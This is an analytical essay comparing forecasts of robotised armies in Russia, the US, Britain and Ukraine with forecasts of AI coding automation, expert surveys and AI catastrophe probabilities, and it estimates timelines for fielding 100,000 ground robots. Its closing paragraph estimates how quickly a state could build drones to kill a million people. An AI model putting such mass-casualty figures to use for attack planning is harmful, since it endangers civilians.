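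In May 2026 a Ukrainian officer still called Russia's use of ground robots "experimental", and according to an internal Russian document, each robot covered an average of 3 kilometres a week. Oryx, a website that counts losses from published photos and videos, had recorded 69 destroyed Russian ground robots and 247 Ukrainian ones. Ukraine's defence ministry later counted more than 4,000 hits on Russian robots in 2026, so published footage probably misses most of them. Even so, Russia has not robotised 30% of its army's equipment, since the army also uses horses to haul supplies.

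Armies also borrow these numbers from one another. Allik, Fahey and colleagues (*The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, 2021) quote a Russian expert who wrote in 2016 that US forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030. They argue that Russia's programme grew partly out of fear that other leading armies were ahead. If armies base their targets on their rivals', similar targets in several countries are not independent evidence that the targets are realistic.

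The best-known American forecast, that robots could replace some soldiers by 2030, got its date from headline writers. In January 2014 General Robert Cone, who ran the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said the army was studying whether brigades could shrink from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000, with robots making up for some of the loss. *U.S. Army Considers Replacing Thousands of Soldiers With Robots* (Ackerman) quotes him at some length, and *Smarter robots likely in Army's future, planners say* (Vergun, 2014) gives the army's own account. Cone names no year in either. "By 2030" appears in the headlines of HuffPost's *Army General Says Robots Could Replace Some Soldiers By 2030* (2014) and Popular Science's *Robots May Replace One-Fourth Of U.S. Combat Soldiers By 2030, Says General*.

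The second of those headlines also gets the soldiers wrong, because Cone mainly wanted to cut support troops. Ackerman puts the usual split at one-third combat soldiers to two-thirds support, and Cone suggested that half and half might be possible. If those ratios applied inside a brigade:

- A brigade of 4,000 has about 1,333 combat soldiers and 2,667 in support.
- A brigade of 3,000 has 1,500 of each.

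The smaller brigade would have 1,167 fewer support soldiers and 167 more combat soldiers.

Cone set no deadline for his idea, so nobody can say that it failed. The robot then most closely associated with it was the LS3, a four-legged load carrier that the Marine Corps shelved in 2015 because its engine was too noisy. Ackerman also reported that the army expected to shrink from 540,000 people to 420,000 by 2019. It had about 480,000 that year, so even a five-year forecast of the army's own size was off by about 60,000.

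In November 2020 General Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, suspected that a force designed for the 2030s could be an army of 120,000, "of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows?", as quoted in The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army*. Engadget's *UK general says a quarter of the army could be robots* adds that he was not setting firm targets. His figures leave 90,000 people, more than the 82,000 or so that the regular army was then aiming for. Unless he was counting reservists, the robots would have been added to the army without replacing any soldiers.

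A week earlier the head of the British Army, General Mark Carleton-Smith, had said he wanted teams of people and machines to be commonplace by 2025, according to The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says*. That date has passed, but "commonplace" is too vague to judge whether the goal was met.

General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed in July 2024 that 25 to 33% of the US military would be robotic in ten to fifteen years, or between 2034 and 2039 (Ceder 2024). Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) reports that he expected the number of human troops to fall as robots arrived. While still chairman, he had predicted that much of the world's armies, navies and air forces would be robotic in 15 years or less, according to South China Morning Post's *Top US general predicts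 much of world’s armies, navies and air forces*.

Milley didn't specify what he would count, so his forecast could be right or wrong for the same army. Suppose an army has 100,000 soldiers, 5,000 crewed vehicles, 2,000 ground robots and 100,000 small drones. Ground robots make up 2% of soldiers and ground robots combined, and 29% of ground vehicles. If the drones count as well, just over half of the army is robotic.

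### Ukraine's shorter targets

Ukraine sets its targets months ahead rather than decades. In 2025 its officials said the country intended to produce up to 15,000 ground robots by the end of the year, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s expanding robot army can help address manpower shortages*. Kirichenko reports that the defence ministry later claimed to have beaten all its ground robot supply targets for that year.

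A later announcement casts doubt on the 15,000 figure. In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year. Military Times (2026) describes this as more than double the total for 2025, so the 2025 total was below 12,500. The ministry may have met lower internal targets, or military units may have bought the remaining robots themselves. If neither explains the gap, Ukraine fell at least a sixth short of its public figure.

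Ukraine also fell a little short of its next target. By about the end of June it had just over 22,000 robots under contract, or 88% of the target. That is still a very good result, since the target required contracts to double twice within a year. Unlike the generals who looked ten years ahead, Ukraine knew its manufacturers, had money to spend and needed the machines at once.

Fedorov also wanted robots to perform all front-line logistics, a goal that Ukrainska Pravda dates to 2026. Progress towards this goal is harder to measure than the number of contracts. The ministry's count of robot missions has risen steeply, but it doesn't show how many supply trips soldiers still make on foot or by truck, so the share of the work that robots do is unknown.

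Commanders' forecasts about infantry are harder still to check. The Insider reports that Ukraine's defence forces plan to replace up to 30% of their personnel in the most difficult areas with robots. This resembles the Third Army Corps' target of replacing a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, and may be the same plan attributed to the defence forces as a whole. The Lowy Institute points out that each ground-robot mission still typically takes a team of soldiers, so whether the forecasts prove right will depend on whether commanders count the posts robots fill or the number of soldiers no longer needed.

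### Dates for AI software

The timetable in the story *AI 2027* starts with an AI system becoming a superhuman programmer in March 2027. That is earlier than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the date by which he thought it was as likely as not to exist, was 2030, while the group's model at the time gave December 2028.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have since moved their dates later, then earlier. They now forecast a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast had slipped to late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April they brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They moved the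 dates slightly earlier again in the summer.

New measurements explain part of the April change. METR estimates the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a set success rate. Newer data persuaded Kokotajlo that this length was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He also decided that an automated coder would need to handle only tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. At a doubling every four months, that shortens the forecast by log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6 months, so the lower requirement could account for about a third of his 18-month revision.

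The group's later method, described by the AI Futures Project in its second-quarter update, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates are:

1. AI currently makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it.
2. That gain doubles every 5 months.
3. An automated coder corresponds to a speed of 20 times, a gain of 19.

The gain has to double about 4.2 times (log₂ 19), which takes 21 months and leads to spring 2028. But his lower bound for the current speed, based on a METR study, is 1.04 times. From there, the gain has to double 8.9 times, which takes about 44 months and leads to spring 2030. So even if the trend continues perfectly, the simple calculation gives a range of two years.

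Much of the evidence for that trend comes from people's impressions of their own work. Anthropic's staff reported working 1.25 times as fast in one survey and 4 times as fast in another seven months later, but the first group consisted of heavy users of the company's programming tool. The forecasters suspect that the staff overestimate the effect, but calculate that if the bias is constant, the gain still doubles about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo's figure of five months is longer partly because he defers to other researchers who think growth is slower.

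They also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and were reassured when revenue, programming speed and task length all gave similar dates for an automated coder. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since each method has different weaknesses. But all three are based on the same recent burst of progress, and for each they had to guess what level would mark an automated coder. If progress slowed, all three dates would probably be too early.

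Kokotajlo's group has also graded its scenario, estimating that real progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The grading has some value because the group wrote down specific predictions in advance, though it chose which predictions to make and graded them itself. The group admits that several predictions were wrong. China hasn't merged its AI projects, AI companies are less secure than in the story, and one measure of public attention to AI has hardly changed.

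All these dates now assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Before the summer update, the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Under the current assumption, Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His real-world probabilities should be lower, because regulation, war or shortages could delay AI.

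### What surveys measure

Slight changes in a survey question can move the answer by decades. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Both questions assumed that science would continue without major disruption.

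In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060. A 13-year shift in one year means these experts were reacting to the latest systems, such as ChatGPT, more than applying a settled theory of progress. The 2023 answers are now old enough that the same people might answer quite differently.

Forecasters with good records have also underestimated AI software. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts in various risks and 89 "superforecasters", who had done unusually well on earlier short-term questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, on average, of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

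In the same tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1% and 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events like these, and the superforecasters' success with elections and wars over a year or two may not carry over to forecasts for the rest of the century.

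A probability of catastrophe is also not a forecast of when it would happen. A researcher who expects superhuman AI in 2030 might put the chance of extinction at 1% because he thinks developers will control it, while another who expects it in 2060 might put the chance at 50%. The AI Impacts survey set no deadline when it asked about the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%.

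### The forecasts by event

| Event | Who and when | Date or probability | Conditions or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots' share of an army** | | | |
| A third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned | US Congress, 2000 | 2015 | Missed |
| 30% of Russia's combat power or equipment | Russian government, by 2016 | 2025 | Missed on land; probably met if drone strikes count |
| US brigades of 3,000 instead of 4,000 | Cone, 2014 | None; the press added 2030 | An option under study |
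| 30,000 robots in a British army of 120,000 | Carter, 2020 | 2030s | Not a target |
| 25 to 33% of the US military | Milley, 2024 | 2034 to 2039 | A guess |
| A third of one corps' front-line troops | Third Army Corps, 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| **Robots bought or used** | | | |
| Up to 15,000 Ukrainian ground robots | Ukrainian officials, 2025 | End of 2025 | Probably missed |
| 25,000 more under contract | Fedorov, April 2026 | Mid-2026 | About 88% met |
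| All Ukrainian front-line logistics by robot | Fedorov, April 2026 | 2026 | No published measure |
| Humanoids with the US military | Pathak, May 2026 | May to November 2027 | The manufacturer's aim |
| **AI software** | | | |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median mid-2028 | Slightly earlier since |
| Automated coder | Lifland, April 2026 | Median mid-2030 | Slightly earlier since |
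| Automated coder | Halstead, summer 2026 | 60% by January 2030 | If AI advances as fast as is feasible |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 | If science continues undisrupted |
| Every occupation automatable | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 | The same |
| **Machines that don't need people** | | | |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra, 2026 | Over 50% within ten years | Assumes fast progress in AI research |
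| Self-sufficient AI | Lee, 2026 | Median 50 years | May never happen |
| **Catastrophe** | | | |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | Tournament, 2022 | 12% (AI experts), 2.1% (superforecasters) | By 2100 |
| AI causes extinction | Tournament, 2022 | 3% and 0.38% | By 2100 |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | No deadline |
| AI-enabled coup in the United States | Davidson | 10% | "Very made up" |
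| Extinction by drone swarm | Turchin | 1% | No period given |

None of the forecasters in the table gives a date for an army with more robots than people. Milley's earlier remark about "much of" the world's forces comes closest, but he could have meant ships and aircraft. Turchin gives the only probability specifically for deaths from autonomous weapons, and it is for human extinction. A swarm that killed a million people would fall far below the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million. The table therefore has no forecast for mass killing on this smaller scale, which is the kind cheap drones could do soonest.

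### From software to a machine army

Military robots have tended to arrive later than their sponsors expected. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA spent over $1 billion on AI for military uses between 1983 and 1993, then cancelled the programme because progress was too slow. Even if AI software arrives early, robots may not, because someone still has to adapt the software to the battlefield, build the machines and reorganise the army around them.

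Suppose an army wants 100,000 armed ground robots that can drive themselves and guard positions with few operators. The chain starts with the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's programming, because it could presumably help write the robots' software. The fast column describes a country in a hurry, and the slow column describes a country at peace.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
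| Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Reliable software for driving and guarding (assumed) | 1 year | 3 years |
| A version that troops can use | 8 months | 91 months |
| Production of 100,000 robots | 2.3 years | 10 years |
| Training, repair units and reorganisation (assumed) | 1 year | 3 years |
| **Force ready** | **Mid-2033** | **Early 2054** |

The times for the third step come from the Congressional Research Service. The 91 months is the average time the Pentagon took, according to a 2017 study, to go from first comparing the options for a new system to having an initial version in service. The eight months is how long Project Maven took to go from its creation in April 2017 to using a prototype in combat, but Maven only had to analyse video from drones that already existed. The fast production figure assumes Ukraine's contracting rate of 22,000 robots in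 half a year, though most of those are supply carts. The slow figure assumes 10,000 a year.

The gap between the two columns grows from two years in the first row to more than 20 in the last. Forecasters argue at length over the first row, but in this example production and Pentagon procurement matter much more.

An army could save time by building the robots and training its mechanics while it waited for the software. The fast version could then be ready in early 2030. The risk is that robots built in 2027 might lack the cameras or computers that the 2030 software requires. However, adding up typical delays tends to give a date that is too early, because a step that should take one year can take ten but can't finish more than a year early.

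War would speed up purchasing but also destroy robots. At Ukraine's rate, the army would receive about 3,670 robots a month. If it lost 10% of its fleet every month, the fleet would stop growing at 36,700. To keep 100,000 in the field, it would need 10,000 new ones a month, nearly three times as many as Ukraine contracts for.

In *AI 2027*, the whole chain takes about a year because a superhuman AI designs the robots and runs the factories. The history of military purchasing can't rule this out, since no army has had such help. But anyone who adopts the scenario's dates for robots is forecasting factories as well as software, and later revisions to the scenario mainly concern software.

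Small aerial drones need much less of this chain. They don't have to cross mud or climb stairs, and Ukraine already uses at least 200,000 a month. A state with similar factories that wanted to attack a population would still need software that reliably finds people. Under the most favourable assumptions about hit rates, it could build enough drones in ten months to kill a million people.
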